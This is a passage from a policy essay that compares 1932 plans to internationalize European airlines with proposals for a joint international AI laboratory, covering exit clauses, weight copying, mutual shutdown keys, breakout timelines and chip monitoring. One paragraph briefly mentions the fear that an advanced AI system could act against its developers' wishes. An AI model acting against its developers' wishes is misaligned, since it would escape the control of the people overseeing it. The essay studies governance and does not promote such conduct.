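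Omitting an exit clause would not necessarily keep members in the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. But a fundamental change of circumstances can sometimes justify leaving, and Finke thinks an outsider's sudden chance of overtaking the members might qualify.

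The plans also differ in what a departing state could take with it. If France had left, it would have taken back its aircraft, and the League would have had fewer. A state that left a joint laboratory could keep everything its researchers had learned and perhaps a copy of the model weights. The laboratory would lose some chips and staff, and would then have a rival familiar with its work.

Some writers whom Finke cites would let members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt the others' work. Nobody in 1932 could have disabled another country's airliners remotely in this way. The keys would make breakout much harder, but they would also leave an innocent member helpless if the others misused them. France wrote the release clause to prevent that kind of helplessness.

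### Six French clauses rewritten for an AI laboratory

The League of Nations published the most detailed version of the airline plan as Conf. D. 115. Rewriting six of its clauses for an AI laboratory gives a more exact idea of what carries over:

| Clause for airlines | Version for an AI laboratory | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Unions may own transport aircraft above the weight limit | Only the laboratory may own models trained above the compute limit | Harder |
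| States buy existing large aircraft from their owners and contribute them | States buy existing frontier models and contribute them | Much harder |
| Members share aircraft orders and heavy repairs equitably | Members share orders for chips and data centers equitably | Harder for chips |
| Members help the Unions fly over their territory | Members help the laboratory send its services across their territory | Almost meaningless |
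| Directors and pilots come from member states in fair proportion | Directors and researchers come from member states in fair proportion | Harder for researchers |
| The League may requisition the aircraft, and members promise not to capture them | A governing body may take over the models, and members promise not to copy them | Requisition easier, promise harder to check |

The clause on buying existing aircraft is the hardest to apply to AI. Luft Hansa could not have kept a Ju 52 after handing it over, but an AI company could hand over a model and secretly keep a copy, and its staff would still know how to train another. The transfer would be complete only if the company also gave up its largest data centers or accepted permanent inspection.

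The overflight clause mattered because any country along an air route could block the route. An AI model in one country can serve users in another without the cooperation of the countries in between. A user's own government could still block the service, but its refusal wouldn't cut off users in other countries. The Union could also have offered members a place on Europe's air routes, a bargaining tool the laboratory would lack.

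The French staffing quota was meant to stop any one country from dominating the operating companies. A similar quota for directors could stop any one country from dominating a laboratory. But a quota for researchers would force the laboratory to turn away some of the most skilled applicants. It would also spread sensitive knowledge among more countries, which was a minor problem with pilots.

Requisition is the only clause that would clearly be easier to carry out with an AI laboratory than with aircraft. The League would have needed crews, fuel and the cooperation of many airports to use the aircraft it requisitioned. A governing body that controlled a laboratory's computers could cut off one user and admit another within minutes. This speed would be useful in an emergency, but it also makes it more urgent to decide who can give the order.

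### Who could break out now

Breakout took years in the 1930s. The bomber version of the Ju 52, for example, came about two years after the plane's first flight. The gaps between countries in AI are now a matter of months, and Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven.

States can also obtain strong models without stealing them, because some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. The airline plans faced no similar problem. The Union would have taken every large airliner out of national hands, at least on paper, but nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. Any state with enough chips could therefore run a capable model that somebody else had trained, and a joint laboratory founded now could have a monopoly only on later models.

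The monopoly could still become valuable if governments stopped frontier training everywhere else, because the published models would then improve only slowly and the laboratory's lead would grow. If governments failed, a lead of about seven months would leave the laboratory little time to slow down and study a dangerous model. Hatz summarizes work by Stafford and colleagues, who modeled technology races and found them particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched.

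China is the state most likely to break out if it is outside the coalition, since it already has frontier developers. The United States is the member most likely to do so, because it would have half the computing power in Forethought's plan. A smaller member could copy the weights but would probably not have enough chips to train the next model.

### Reasons to think 1932 is a poor guide

Far fewer states matter for AI than mattered for aviation. Thirty-nine delegations took sides in the Air Commission's argument over weight, and leaving out any of the main European air powers would have made an airline union much less useful. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier training. It would be simpler to negotiate than a convention for 50 states, although each country would have a veto in practice.

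The dangers also differ. History News Network's *The shadow of the airliner* calls the fear of converted airliners "somewhat overdrawn", and an airliner was never a threat to its owner. Some people fear that an advanced AI system could act against its developers' wishes, and the country that built it might then be the first to suffer. A government that believed this would have a reason for restraint that no air power had in 1932. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate would take the risk about as seriously as their predecessors took nuclear war in the 1960s.

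Few governments have acted as if they believe it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that AI brings a country prestige, while chemical and nuclear weapons bring it disapproval. Leaders would also have to act mostly on forecasts, and in this respect 1932 is a better guide than 1946, when people had already seen what an atomic bomb could do.

Trager expects that in the near term, attacking civilians with autonomous weapons will be easier than defending against such attacks, and quotes Baldwin's line about the bomber as a parallel. Eight years after Baldwin's speech, the Royal Air Force was using radar to direct its fighters in the Battle of Britain, which Vaynman and Volpe treat as the beginning of modern air defense. A treaty based on Baldwin's forecast would soon have needed revision, and an AI treaty based on today's forecasts probably would too.

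Monitoring has improved as well. Allied inspectors in Germany after 1919 had to monitor about 7,000 factories, many of which could make both civilian and military goods. Vaynman and Volpe cite the historian Richard Shuster's example of Rhein-Metall, a firm that produced artillery under cover of railway work. Today, only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, and satellites can photograph large construction sites. But states would still have to agree to let inspectors find out how the chips were being used.

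### Political obstacles that would recur

As with aviation, the leading country would have to give up an advantage. Trager thinks arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful, and the American refusal to share its airliners in 1944 fits this view well. The United States might still give up its advantage in AI if it feared its own models or expected to lose its lead anyway.

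Like Germany in 1932, China would be asked to accept a smaller share of power than its rivals in return for a promise of better treatment later. But China has a far stronger bargaining position, because it could offer to stop AI work that other countries want stopped, whereas Germany had no air force to give up. This makes an unequal plan even less likely to succeed.

Governments would probably also ask to keep their existing military uses. Britain wanted to keep bombing in "outlying regions", and the American armed forces now use an AI platform called the Maven Smart System. The Alva Myrdal Centre discusses Maven in connection with a mistaken strike on a school. An exemption for such systems would be harder to contain than the British one, because a state could immediately put a model trained for an exempt military purpose to other uses, whereas a bomber in Iraq was far from European cities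 such as Paris.

Distance also helped the planners of the 1930s. American airliners could not cross the Atlantic to bomb Europe, so a union of European airlines could have protected Paris and London without American consent. But an AI model trained in California or Beijing can affect Europe immediately. The European Future AI Lab may give European countries more influence over how AI develops, but it cannot protect them from models trained elsewhere.
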